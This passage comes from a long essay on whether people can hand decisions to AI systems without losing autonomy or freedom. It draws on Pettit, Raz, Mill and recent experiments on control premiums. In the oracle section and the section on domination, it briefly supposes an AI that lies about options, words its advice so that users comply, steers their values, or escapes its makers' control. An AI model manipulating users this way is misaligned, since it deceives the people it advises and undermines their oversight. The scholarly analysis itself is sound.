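The victims in these examples are aliens and children, so the examples support stopping people from harming others, which hardly anyone disputes. They don't show that an AI should be able to overrule Ruth about Aberdeen for her own good. Luck's comparison with parenting comes closer to showing this. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children as little as they can, but should keep some power their children cannot control, because children would otherwise lose intimacy and adequate care. But Luck accepts that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, and he doesn't argue that adults are to an AI as children are to their parents.

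Another problem is who decides which reasons are right. Luck tells his readers that the machine was right to intervene, but the people in his story would have only the machine's word for it, and by then they would be too corrupt to judge. Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

He doesn't deny that it would dominate people, only that this would have to be bad. Sparrow grants that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he would call that prospect a threat rather than a promise. Both therefore agree that life under such a machine would be servitude in Pettit's sense. They disagree about how much people should give up to avoid it, which can't be settled by defining domination.

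### An oracle that Ruth can ignore

Sparrow's superintelligence could stop people from doing what they want, whereas an oracle only answers questions. If the oracle recommends Aberdeen, Ruth can stay in Leeds and nothing will happen to her. The oracle doesn't seem to meet even Pettit's first condition, the capacity to interfere.

But Pettit counts more than force as interference. He thinks a person is free only if no one else has the power to remove, obstruct or hide their options, and an adviser is well placed to hide them. If the oracle lies about rents in Aberdeen, or deliberately hides the possibility of working remotely, it has interfered with Ruth's choice even though she could have ignored its advice.

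A lot then depends on whether she could find out. Rost discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit further crimes, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. Rost thinks the line between advising and deciding can hold when the gap in ability is modest, because the judges can still judge for themselves, but doubts it would hold if the gap were enormous. An oracle that understood Ruth well enough could presumably word any recommendation so that she would follow it. She would still have the right to ignore it, but, like a long-term earring wearer who is free to take the earring off, she probably wouldn't use it.

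On Pettit's account, an oracle dominates Ruth if it can mislead her at will and she has no real way of noticing or of going elsewhere, regardless of how often she obeys it. Kant would care a great deal about how often she obeys and why, even if the oracle were honest and easy to replace. So Ruth could be a minor in Kant's sense without having a master. The reverse is also possible, since someone living under a despot can still think for herself.

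With today's AI systems, the more plausible master is the company that runs them. It can change the system's answers overnight, and Ruth has no say in it. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) makes a similar case about the algorithms that select advertisements and social media posts. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browsing window because advertisements for rings might otherwise follow him across devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, yet he has changed his behaviour to suit an algorithm he can't control. Hamilton likens him to a slave who flatters his master. The comparison is strained, since the private window takes only a click or two, and Hamilton admits that the stakes are low. His examples of executives who decide what political speech their platforms will carry before an election are much stronger.

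People can delete their accounts, but Hamilton answers that escaping the data collection would mean almost entirely disconnecting from the internet, even for work, and that people who leave social media still live under politicians chosen by those who stay. How far this applies to Ruth's adviser depends on her alternatives. If several companies offer good advisers and she can easily switch, none of them has much power over her. But if her employer, her bank and her doctor all use the same one, ignoring its advice at home will do little to free her from its power.

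Hamilton also describes the contrary view of Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves less room for officials' discretion, moods and pride. They add conditions. When a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, for example, customers must be able to challenge its decisions, or it may transmit the will of its creators. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, because if the algorithm has no will, the will that counts belongs to the bank or the software company.

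This is more hopeful for Ruth than Sparrow's argument, because courts and legislatures have long experience of constraining companies. Hamilton wants firms to explain their algorithms' recommendations and make them easier to override, and wants international institutions that can hold those firms to account. With protections like these, Ruth might follow the same advice as before and no longer have a master. These protections would not help against a machine that had escaped its makers' control, because the company would then be as much a pet as Ruth.

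### The family pet and the contented slave

Some people like the idea of being an AI's pet. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told a technology conference in 2015 that the thought of AI being in charge of everything had scared him at first but now comforted him (Fortune, 2015). He expected that hundreds of years from now, people would be treated much as dogs are. He said people want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time" (The Independent, *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak*). He also said that if the technology turned on us, it would surprise us.

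A wish like this doesn't answer Sparrow, even though nobody seems to wrong Wozniak by giving him what he wants. Domination depends on who has power over whom, and wanting a master doesn't reduce the master's power. *Freedom*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes a prisoner who adjusts his wishes until he wants only what the warden wants for him. If getting what he wanted were enough to make him free, he could free himself without leaving his cell, so his contentment shows at most that he no longer minds being there.

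A servant's wish to keep obeying may not be good evidence even about his own welfare if it is an adaptive preference, meaning one shaped by the options he had. Aesop's fox decides that the grapes are sour after failing to reach them, so his opinion is poor evidence about the grapes. La Boétie thought that people born under a tyrant obey without regret because they have known nothing else, and Kant wrote that a man can grow fond of depending on others' guidance because nobody ever let him try to use his own understanding. Someone who had lived under a kind machine since birth might sincerely prefer it to deciding for herself, without the experience to compare the two.

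Critics of delegation take this too far if they treat both contentment and discontent as symptoms of servitude, because then no evidence could count in the machine's favour. Wozniak's wish also wasn't an adaptive preference, because no machine ruled him in 2015 and he had spent decades making his own decisions. He may have been joking, or he may have thought that computers would look after people better than people do. He didn't go on to live like a pet, either. In March 2026, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak admits he’s ‘disappointed a lot’ by AI* that he hardly used AI at all.

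His wish also doesn't show whether anything dominated him. A user who calls a chatbot "Master" can still close the window, and a woman who hates taking advice may work for a firm whose software sets her hours, with no way to appeal. To find out which of them has a master, we have to look at what they could refuse and what they would lose by refusing.

Adjusting to circumstances isn't always a mistake. A runner who injures her knee may take up swimming and come to love it, and nobody thinks she is deceived about swimming. The prisoner's preference is suspect because he can't test it. Ruth could switch off the AI system, make her own decisions for three months, and then see whether she still wanted to hand them over. If she did, that would be fairly good evidence that the arrangement suited her, and Mill would count her return to it in its favour. But it would be evidence only about Ruth, since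 she can't consent for everyone else such a machine might rule. And a company that could take away her off switch would still have power over her, even if she was happy to return to the arrangement.

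## Whether deferring to a better judge is compatible with autonomy

Even if Ruth has no master, she may have stopped governing her own life if she does whatever the system recommends. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose conditions for autonomous choice Danaher borrows, gave the best-known argument that a person can obey someone else and still govern her own life.

### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. He answers with the service conception of authority, which holds that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have. Raz mainly had governments and laws in mind, and a chatbot doesn't claim a right to be obeyed. But Kirby's *The Service Conception* (2017) quotes a passage in which Raz compares following an authority with taking advice or using a technical device,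 so his tests need only a fairly small extension to cover an AI system.

The main test is the normal justification thesis, which *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) quotes in full. Under this thesis, the normal way to show that one party has authority over a person is to show that she would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting that party's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Those reasons can include ones she doesn't know about. If a drug would damage her kidneys, she has a reason not to take it even if nobody has told her.

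Under Raz's pre-emption thesis, which Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, a directive that Ruth accepts as binding "should replace some of" her other reasons rather than be added to them. So if she gives the system's recommendation a lot of weight but still adds up the pros and cons herself, she isn't treating it as an authority. She can think about the reasons it replaces as much as she likes, but she must not act on them. The rationale, as with AI preemptionism, is that someone who overrules a more reliable judge will mostly be overruling correct answers.

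Raz's independence condition limits deference to matters where acting on the right reasons counts for more than deciding for oneself. As Kirby explains, Raz thinks autonomous people partly create their own moral world, because their projects, commitments and relationships help to determine what is valuable for them. Someone who never made these choices would miss out on helping to create that world, even if someone else made every choice correctly.

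Kirby also lists the condition that an authority's directives must come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons its subjects already have. A system that recommends whichever pension fund pays its maker the most commission fails this condition, even if the fund happens to be good.

In Raz's theory, Ruth's wish to obey counts for very little. Her consent generally can't make an authority legitimate if following it wouldn't help her do what she has reason to do, though it may decide marginal cases. So a machine might have no authority to run a person's life even if she badly wanted it to.

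### A dose, a pension and a marriage

Ruth has to decide what dose of a blood thinner to take, which of the thirty funds in her employer's pension scheme to invest in, and whether to marry her partner, who has proposed just as she has started thinking again about an old boyfriend. Suppose the system has a better record than people like Ruth in all three areas. Patients who follow it have fewer clots and bleeds, savers end up with more money, and couples it has matched are happier and stay together longer than couples who chose for themselves. The claim about couples is purely a stipulation, but if we grant it, the normal justification thesis supports deferring to the system in all three decisions.

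The dose easily meets the independence condition, because working out the milligrams herself wouldn't make Ruth's life more her own. Raz's theory also allows the system to have authority over her but not over her neighbour. His example is a pharmacologist, who doesn't need to defer to the law about which drugs are safe, because she can judge that herself, but who should defer to it on other subjects. If the neighbour is a pharmacologist who sets doses as well as the system does, the system has no authority over her on doses.

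Most of the pension decision is like the dose, since it depends on charges and on how widely a fund spreads its investments. But Ruth also has to decide how much to give up now for an old age she may not reach, and perhaps whether she minds owning part of an arms manufacturer. If she answers those questions and the system finds the fund that best fits her answers, she is deferring to it only about how to achieve her own aims.

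The independence condition may rule out deferring to the system about whether to marry. Part of what would make the marriage valuable to Ruth is that she chose to commit to this person, and that choice matters to her partner too. Danaher discusses Evan Selinger's objection to apps that send affectionate messages on a schedule, which is that some messages matter because the sender is thinking of the recipient at that moment. If Ruth says yes because the system told her to, her partner could reasonably feel that she hasn't answered for herself.

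Raz's condition may not rule out letting a machine choose a spouse, because it compares the value of deciding for oneself with the value of deciding well. If the system has found out that the old boyfriend put two previous wives in hospital, avoiding him matters more than working it out alone. Many people have also let their parents choose a spouse without feeling that they had lost control of their lives. For them, the commitment that matters may begin after the wedding. The condition provides no way to weigh the two values against each other, so people who disagree about whether a machine should pick a spouse will also disagree about whether the condition is met.

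Raz adds that an authority must be knowable, meaning that its subjects can reliably tell that it is legitimate. Kirby thinks parts of Raz's work conflict with this requirement, but that Raz needs it to claim that a person who obeys an authority keeps her "ultimate self-reliance", because she uses her own judgement to decide whom to follow. Ruth could look up trials of the dosing system. The pension system would be harder to check, since the results take thirty years and may be due to luck. With the marriage, she would see only how one choice turned out, and she might learn little about these two men from averages over thousands of couples. Even if the system were the better judge, she might have poor grounds for thinking so. If it manipulated her into obeying, she might marry well without relying on her own judgement at any point.

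### Following out of habit

Quigley accepts Raz's standard but argues that replacing one's own reasons doesn't meet it. In one example, a government sensibly restricts travel between districts during a pandemic, and a man has a suffering relative a few streets away, across the boundary. He knows less about epidemics than the government does, so pre-emption seems to require him to stay at home. But he also has what Quigley calls accidental expertise, because he knows something about this particular case that the people who drew the boundary did not.

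Raz allows people to disobey when a mistake is so clear that they don't need to deliberate. Quigley answers that many mistakes are less obvious and only raise suspicion. Early in 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised that masks would do little for the general public but that medical staff needed them. People without medical training could see that this advice was inconsistent, but they had to deliberate to work out what to do, and pre-emption forbids acting on that kind of deliberation.

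He proposes a habit of obedience instead. Most people drive to work the same way every day without deliberating until they see roadworks. Similarly, Ruth could take whatever dose the system recommends each morning. If it suddenly doubled the dose, or gave two different answers to the same question, she would stop and consider everything she knew, including the system's good record.

Full deference can make Ruth less accurate when she has information the system lacks. Suppose that on one kind of yes-or-no question the system is still right nine times in ten, but she is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 140 questions in a thousand, and she will be right on 95 of those. Deferring every time would correct 45 of her mistakes but replace 95 right answers with wrong ones. Relying on her own judgment is better only if she really is right that often, and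 people overrate themselves. Quigley suggests disobeying only when one's final confidence is above, say, 75%. Ruth's would be 68% when they disagree, so she would still follow the system, losing a few right answers but guarding against overconfidence.

The habit seems clearly better than full deference on Raz's own terms, provided something alerts Ruth when the system goes wrong. Roadworks are easy to see, but a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph looks just like a right one. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that AI systems mostly lack the warning signs that pilots and radiologists learn to recognise in other machines. They recommend building some in, such as an alert when a case is unlike the system's training data. Without such alerts, a habit of following an AI could become full deference in practice.

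### The case for deferring on grounds of welfare

Raz leaves room for decisions that people should make themselves even if they make them worse. Someone who thinks that only good results matter will want to know why. A supporter of this view can give four reasons for deferring to an AI that gets better results:

1. People neglect scale. One trapped child moves them more than a statistic about thousands, and they give too little thought to people who will live after them.
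2. People are morally confused. Their intuitions evolved for life in small tribes, and a machine could draw on more knowledge and reason more consistently.
3. People fail to coordinate. Climate change and pandemics need joint action that individual choices don't produce. Hobbes thought this kind of problem required a sovereign, and the sovereign could be software.
4. People fail to get what they themselves want. They drink too much, buy things that don't work, and fall in and out of love. If they are more satisfied when a system chooses for them, then insisting on choosing is just another bias.

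Critics reply to the argument from scale that people have particular attachments and don't exist to maximise the total good. An impartial system would count Ruth's mother as one frail woman among millions, and might send Ruth wherever her salary would pay for the most malaria nets. This objection works against a system that ignores Ruth's attachments, but not against one that takes them as given. Raz's theory doesn't require the system to ignore them, since her mother is among the reasons Ruth already has. So the argument from scale is a decent reason to ask the system where to give £500, but a poor reason to let it decide about Aberdeen.

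Critics also say that some goods have no common measure, so no amount of salary equals a Sunday Ruth spends with her mother. Supporters can answer that Ruth has to choose anyway, without a common measure either. That is fair, but they then lose their best argument, because a track record is no reason to defer where there is no right answer. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, adds that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. Ruth may find out how much those Sundays matter to her only when she has to decide whether to give them up.

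The argument from moral confusion undermines itself, because people who have almost no idea what a good future looks like can hardly be confident that maximising expected value is the right rule to give a machine. They can still sensibly ask for help, just as a person who is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator. But that person can check the calculator by counting, and moral answers have no comparable check. The objection is therefore strongest against arrangements that nobody could reverse.

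Quigley points out that a tyrant can also achieve coordination with harsh punishments, so coordination isn't enough to make an authority legitimate. Critics of deference add that if everyone follows one decision rule, society stops running the experiments it learns from. This worry is serious for a machine that picks everyone's career, but slight for one that times the traffic lights. In any case, Ruth can't solve a coordination problem by obeying her own assistant while everyone else does as they please.

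The last argument is the hardest to dismiss, because it appeals only to what Ruth wants. Critics reply that struggling with decisions and learning from mistakes are part of a good life. This is hard to believe about some mistakes. A man who has resolved every January for ten years to stop drinking probably won't learn much from the eleventh attempt. Danaher was hopeless at budgeting until his bank's software began to sort his spending and suggest savings. He now saves more each month and no longer tries to keep track of his spending in his head. He has no doubt that he is losing some mental ability by relying on the software, and he doesn't mind.

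A better reply is that people's satisfaction with such a system may be an adaptive preference. This objection doesn't apply to Danaher's budgeting software, because he wanted to save money before he had the software and he can see the money in his account.

### Mill on choosing a plan of life

Mill's *On Liberty* defends the idea that choosing is itself part of living well. Mill argued that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He thought a person who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty except the "ape-like" one of imitation. Mill admitted that such a person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asked what he would be worth as a human being.

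Mill gave three reasons to distrust obedience to custom. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow or wrongly interpreted. The custom may be sound but suit other people better. And even if it is sound and suits a person, following it merely because it is the custom does nothing to develop their mind. A good AI system that knew Ruth well could meet the first two objections better than custom does, but the third would still apply just as much.

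But suppose Ruth picks her adviser carefully and reviews the results every December. She is then using her own judgement rather than just imitating someone, because she has to compare records, notice excuses and decide whether the year went well. Someone who hires an architect uses judgement in a similar way without drawing the plans. Mill's argument gives Ruth little reason to work out her own dose or choose her own pension fund. It is also a weaker objection to letting the system decide about Aberdeen.

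Mill's argument keeps some of its force, because the review depends on the abilities that the arrangement leaves unused. To decide whether Aberdeen was a mistake, Ruth has to weigh the money against her mother, which is what she asked the system to do for her. The review protects her if she can still do that, but if she is badly out of practice, she will probably ask the system how the year went. Mill's argument therefore supports a narrower claim, that she needs to make enough large choices herself to be able to judge the ones she hands over.

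### Which losses matter

How much practice people need is partly a factual question, and Danaher contrasts the views of Alfred North Whitehead and Nicholas Carr on it. Whitehead, a mathematician and philosopher, wrote in 1911 that thought is like a cavalry charge, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments. On that view, Ruth should let a machine handle small decisions so that she can think properly about big ones. Carr, a critic of automation, fears that people who stop thinking about small things lose the ability to think about big ones. Danaher replies that Carr would have to show that the decline either spreads well beyond the task people hand over or destroys some especially valuable ability.

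His own approach, from 2018, is to judge case by case. He advises against using an assistant when the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to spread, and the practical benefit is slight. He is also wary when there are few options to sort through and the company behind the assistant has objectionable motives. Budgeting is easy to judge this way. Whether to live in Aberdeen is harder, because deciding where to live may be valuable in itself and the benefit of deciding well is large, so Ruth still has to weigh one against the other.

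Buijsman and colleagues are more specific about what she might lose. They look at autonomy within a particular area of life or work, and divide it into skilled competence and the ability to form values that are authentically one's own. They don't worry about every loss of skill. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but this rarely matters because calculators are reliable and their serious failures are easy to spot. They think losing the ability to judge decisions is worse. In one study they describe, students gave each other concrete and relevant feedback with the help of AI prompts. When the researchers took the prompts away, the feedback became shorter and more generic. Buijsman and colleagues concede that this may show a failure to learn a skill more than the loss of one.

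The damage to values is harder to notice. In another experiment they cite, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant biased for or against it. The posts tended to follow the assistant's bias, and so did the opinions the writers gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues infer that over years of use, people could take on values they would reject if they noticed the change. This goes well beyond an experiment on one topic with opinions measured soon afterwards, and they acknowledge as much by writing "postulate". But Ruth's December review might miss this kind of harm, because she would judge the year by her new values. If she had come to think of monthly visits to her mother as excessive, she would count fewer visits as an improvement.

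They suggest giving the person and the machine separate tasks, having people regularly practise without help, and adding pauses that prompt them to reflect, rather than concluding that she should give up the system. They acknowledge that the evidence for the pauses is still thin.

Koralus argues that modern life presents people with more decisions than they can handle, so someone who refuses all help may lose control of her life just as surely as someone who lets software steer it. He mainly criticises the "nudge", a way of presenting options that makes people more likely to pick one of them while leaving the rest available. The standard example is a pension scheme that enrols employees unless they opt out.

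A default like that may be good for most people today, but Koralus also asks how it affects their ability to adapt. For much of the twentieth century, many employees in Europe and the United States had final-salary pensions, and could sensibly accept what their employer offered with almost no planning. Reforms then made that unwise, and people had to plan for themselves, probably with less practice than they would otherwise have had. An AI assistant could extend such defaults to every part of life, which he calls "autocomplete for life". It could also nudge each person differently, so that Ruth and her neighbour would have no shared experience to complain about. A nudge that barely affects either of them might still matter a great deal across a population. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, notes that shifting each voter by a fraction of a per cent can amount to real power over an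 evenly divided electorate.

Koralus wants AI to behave more like a good philosophy tutor, who raises questions the student has missed and doesn't mind if the student reaches a different conclusion. The aim is for Ruth to reach a judgement that no further relevant question would change. Asking her how she would feel if her mother had a fall in January might change her mind about Aberdeen, and the new view would still be hers. But a system could also steer her through its choice of questions, for example by asking about her mother but never about her career. Koralus accepts that sophists can resemble philosophers. As safeguards, he requires that the system aim at the truth and that users own and control it, but it is hard to check whether either requirement has been met.

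He also doesn't think people should question everything. Someone who has stocked her fridge carefully can eat what is in it without questioning her choices, because they would hold up if she did. A good dosing system could play the same role for Ruth, who wants a dose in milligrams without a long explanation.

### What each view would let Ruth hand over

Applied to the three decisions, the views come out roughly like this:

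| View | Drug dose | Pension fund | Whom to marry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz | Yes, unless she judges doses as well as the system | Yes, once she has settled what the money is for | Probably not |
| Quigley | Yes, by habit, until something looks wrong | Yes, on the same terms | No, since nobody marries often enough to form a habit |
| Welfare alone | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the record is good enough |
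| Mill | Yes | Yes, if she picks the adviser and reviews it | No |
| Danaher | Yes | Yes, unless she distrusts the company's motives | No, because her own engagement is the point |
| Buijsman and colleagues | Yes, with warnings of likely errors | Yes, if she would notice a change in her priorities | No, though it could inform her |
| Koralus | Yes, if the answer would survive her questions | Yes, if she stays able to rethink it | No, but it could question her |

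Ruth's decision about moving to Aberdeen falls somewhere between the decisions about the pension and the marriage. On all the views here, the system could look up rents for her. Someone who cared only about welfare would also let it decide once its record was good enough. Raz would first ask whether it matters more that Ruth lives in the better city or in the one she chose herself. Mill might want to know when she last made a large decision by herself, and Koralus would have the system ask her how often she would really take the train south in February.

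## Experiments in which people pay to keep or give up a choice

Economists have tried to measure how much people will pay to avoid the kind of loss Ruth might suffer by letting a system pick her pension fund or her husband. They have also found that some people will pay to have someone else choose.

### Separating the choice from its result

If Ruth refuses to let the system decide about Aberdeen, she may expect to choose better than it would. She may also want to decide for herself even if the result would be just as good either way. Only the second reason shows an intrinsic preference for choice, which means wanting, or not wanting, to choose for oneself when choosing brings no better outcome. Her refusal looks the same in both cases. Asking her how much she values choosing doesn't help much, because she will probably think of the better results that choosing usually brings.

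Experimenters measure how much people value making their own choices by the control premium, which is the money a person gives up to make a choice personally instead of delegating it. Suppose Ruth plays a game in which she picks one of two boxes and wins £10 if she picks the right one. She has no idea which is right, so she wins half the time and earns an average of £5 a round. An adviser picks the right box nine times in ten and charges a fee every round. The experimenter varies the fee until Ruth no longer minds who chooses. If that happens at £1, delegating would earn her an average of 0.9 × £10 − £1 = £8 a round, so her control premium is £8 − £5 = £3.

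Some of that £3 could still come from overconfidence. If Ruth wrongly believes she picks the right box 60% of the time, she thinks her own choice is worth £6. Then only £2 of the £3 is the value she puts on control, and the other £1 comes from overestimating how good she is at the game.

### Paying to keep a choice from an algorithm

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, ran a game much like this one with 50 people recruited through University College London. The participants first spent 120 rounds picking between pairs of coloured shapes. In half the rounds, a right answer won £10 and a wrong one won nothing. In the other half, a right answer cost nothing and a wrong one lost £10. The researchers asked participants to work out what made some shapes better than others, if anything did, but the results were random.

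In the next 120 rounds, participants could let an adviser choose for them. They knew the advisers were computer algorithms, and before each round they saw a new adviser's success rate and fee. They got no results until the end, when the researchers paid them according to ten rounds drawn at random.

The adviser was the better deal in half the rounds, so someone who cared only about money would have delegated 50% of the time. Participants delegated about 29% of the time. When the adviser was the better deal, they still kept the choice in 47% of rounds where they could win money and 48% of rounds where they could lose it. They delegated to an adviser who was a bad deal only about 5% of the time. Compared with delegating perfectly, they gave up an average of 71p a round when they could win money and 68p when they could lose it.

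The average control premium was much higher, at £3.15 for winnings and £4.18 for losses. It was higher because keeping the choice cost nothing in half the rounds, and participants often delegated when the adviser was a very good deal. Participants were slightly overconfident, estimating that they had been right about 57% of the time when choosing for themselves. Correcting for this reduces the premiums to £2.50 and £3.53, which are still large for a guess between two meaningless shapes.

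The exact sums are a little uncertain because Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write that participants owed the fee only when the adviser was right, but subtract it every time in their worked example. If participants owed it only for right answers, the advisers were better value than in the example, and participants should have delegated even more often than they did.

Participants in this experiment were no more willing to hand over choices that could only hurt them than other choices, though doing so might have left them with less to regret. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also think that participants knew they were losing money, because participants' estimates of how well they had delegated were accurate on average. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because participants made the better decision about whether to delegate in roughly three rounds out of four, and someone could know that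 without knowing which rounds she had got wrong.

People show the same preference when the alternative is another person instead of an algorithm. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, in which people could bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Given how likely they thought each of them was to be right, they should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time.

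### Choosing between things worth the same

A single guess at the end of the session is a fairly crude way to correct for overconfidence, because a participant who said 57% might have felt sure about some pairs of shapes and clueless about others. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) avoid this problem by offering people a choice that, as far as they are concerned, has no right answer.

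They do this in two steps, first finding two lotteries that a participant values equally. One lottery is fixed and pays 600 points with a 25% chance and 1,600 points with a 75% chance, which averages 1,350. The other pays 600 points or a larger prize with equal chances. Someone who cared only about the average would value the two equally when the larger prize was 2,100 points, which also gives an average of 1,350. A more cautious person would want more than 2,100 points to make up for the extra risk. The participant chooses between the lotteries ten times while a computer adjusts the larger prize, which gives a good estimate of the amount that makes her value them equally.

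The second step puts a price on the choice between those two lotteries. The participant can choose for herself or let a stranger choose for her. The stranger gets a fixed payment and so has no stake in the result. The participant makes this decision ten times, at different prices for making the choice herself. Some of the prices are negative, which means that she gets a bonus for choosing. If she turns down the bonus, she would evidently rather not choose.

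Suppose either lottery is worth *U* to her, choosing for herself is worth *d*, and keeping the choice costs *p*. She keeps the choice if *U* + *d* − *p* is greater than *U*, which means *d* is greater than *p*. The value of the lottery cancels out, so the highest price she will pay is the value she places on choosing. For someone who dislikes choosing, *d* is negative.

Of 1,422 online participants, 53.8% would pay to choose, 27.1% would pay to have the stranger choose, and 19.1% would pay nothing either way. Those who wanted to choose would pay 14% of the lottery's average value, and those who wanted to delegate would pay 9%. Across all participants, the average price for choosing was 67 points, or 5% of the lottery's value. The median was 12 points, so the typical participant cared very little, and a minority with strong feelings pulled the average up.

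All of this depends on participants valuing the two lotteries equally. Freundt and colleagues excluded another 370 people because their answers didn't reveal a point of indifference. About half of the remaining participants had answered very consistently. These participants would pay slightly more than the rest, although Freundt and colleagues estimate that choosing could have improved their results by less than 1%. Among 743 participants who kept the choice and then made it, 49.3% took the first lottery. This nearly even split could also hide small preferences in both directions, but those would be too small to explain why people would pay 14% of a lottery's value.

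Ten points in the online experiment were worth less than a penny, so Freundt and colleagues repeated it with higher stakes in a Swiss laboratory, with just over 120 students. On average, the students would pay 43 points to keep the choice, but the median was zero and about 23% would pay to delegate. The average was not significantly different from the online one, but the stakes were still small, since a thousand points were worth only five Swiss francs.

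Freundt and colleagues gave some participants standard questionnaires about how much they like being in control, how free they feel and how capable they think they are. None of the scores was clearly related to the price they would pay to choose their own lottery. Most of the questionnaires measure how much control people feel they have rather than how much they want, but the one about liking control predicted the price no better than the others.

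### Letting a coin decide

Freundt and colleagues also ran a version with 195 people in which a coin replaced the stranger. The average amount people would pay to keep the choice fell from 67 points to 33. About 47% would still pay to choose, and 31% would pay to leave it to the coin.

The participant valued both lotteries equally, so neither the stranger nor the coin could make a bad choice. If people will pay more to keep the choice from a stranger than from a coin, they presumably dislike, in part, having another person decide. Republican theorists, who object to living at another's discretion, might not be surprised, though this stranger had only the power that participants handed over for one lottery.

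The gap has other possible explanations. Participants knew that the coin had a 50% chance of picking each lottery, but had to guess what a stranger would do. The coin experiment took place more than a year after the others and excluded Americans, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. Some participants may also have felt that tossing a coin was a way of making the decision themselves, as someone might when tossing a coin to choose between two restaurants.

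Participants still paid something to keep a coin from deciding for them. A coin has no will, so some of them may have valued choosing itself rather than avoiding someone else's choice. This evidence is weaker, though, because the 97 participants who had answered most consistently would pay only 15 points on average, which is too close to zero to rule out chance.

People who would give up a choice to a coin may not give it up as readily to an AI system. A coin picks Aberdeen for no reason, whereas an AI system compares the two jobs using what it knows about Ruth, in a way that a company has shaped. If people mind being subject to someone else's judgement, they may mind the system's judgement too, or the company's. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that some people might dislike an automated draw even more than a human delegate if they thought of it as a machine. The participants at University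 College London did pay to keep choices from algorithms, but they had no human advisers, so we can't tell from their premiums whether they minded algorithms more or less than people.

What the algorithm is designed to do probably matters too. In *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, Suraci, Cubitt, Starmer and a colleague let people delegate choices between lotteries to one of two algorithms. Most people were happy from the start to use an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest average winnings. Noticeably fewer would use one that tried to predict what they would have chosen themselves. This casts some doubt on the hope that people will trust an AI once it has learned their tastes. Perhaps people find it easier to hand a choice to a rule that they could state themselves. They may also see predicting their tastes as a judgement about them, rather than a calculation like maximising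 winnings.

### Preferring not to choose

More than a quarter of the online participants would give up money to avoid choosing between two lotteries. Freundt and colleagues can't rule out that some of them liked leaving the result to chance. But in a much larger experiment, where chance played no part in which lottery people got, most seemed to prefer making fewer choices.

For *The Value of Choice*, Grüner and Rohde (2022) ran an experiment in an online survey of the German population and analysed the answers of 3,984 people. In the main version, participants chose between three lotteries, each decided by a coin toss. The safest paid €9 or €11, the middle one €7 or €14, and the riskiest €5 or €17. One group saw all three and picked one. The other group saw one lottery on its own and the remaining two as a pair, and could either accept the single lottery or take the pair and then choose between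 the two. The researchers paid 750 randomly drawn participants what their lottery had won.

In the first group, 24% picked the lottery at the top of the list, while 38% of the second group picked the lottery that stood alone. If people cared only about the money, a lottery should be equally popular in both positions. The share picking the middle lottery rose the most, from 20% to 40%. Grüner and Rohde used these answers to estimate what people would pay to make the extra choice, and found a negative average. They put the value of choosing at between −11% and 8% of what the single lottery paid, and estimate that it was positive for about 41% of people.

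A wish to finish the survey quickly doesn't seem to explain the gap. It hardly changed when Grüner and Rohde removed the quickest quarter of participants, with 23% picking the first lottery in the list and 36% the one that stood alone. Careless answers are a more serious concern. Someone who clicks at random picks a given lottery out of three a third of the time, but picks a single lottery over a pair half the time. That would make single lotteries look more popular even if nobody disliked choosing. Many people do seem to have been careless. In a version with a fourth lottery that paid €9 or €14, 39% of the people who saw a plain list picked the safest or the middle lottery, although the fourth paid at least as much as either of them on both sides of the coin, and more on one.

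Random clicking could explain some of the gap, so the true aversion to choosing is probably weaker than it appears in the raw figures. But it can't explain the whole gap. To produce a rise of 14 percentage points, about five people in six would have had to click at random, and then the safest lottery wouldn't have been as clear a favourite as it was.

The German and Swiss results are compatible, because giving up the choice meant something different in each experiment. A German participant who accepted the single lottery knew what she was getting, and she avoided a decision without letting anyone else make it for her. A participant in the Swiss experiment who delegated had to let a stranger decide, and she saved very little effort, since she had already compared similar lotteries ten times. People may dislike both making decisions and having other people make them. The average premium would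 then be positive or negative depending on which of these the experiment involves.

Grüner and Rohde also discuss an experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux, who asked people how much they would pay for sets of options, such as access to media websites. On average, people would pay less for a set than for the best option in it, as though having to choose made the set worth less to them. Only 25–30% valued having more to choose from.

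### Avoiding the effort of deciding

If people dislike the effort of deciding, they should delegate more when keeping the choice takes more effort. *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 674 Americans. Each participant faced 16 investment problems, such as choosing between a certain $2 and an even chance of $5 or 50 cents. In each problem, they could pay 25 cents to have their own choice or get the choice of someone called Pat for free. They knew that Pat usually made the most common choices, but not what Pat had chosen in each problem.

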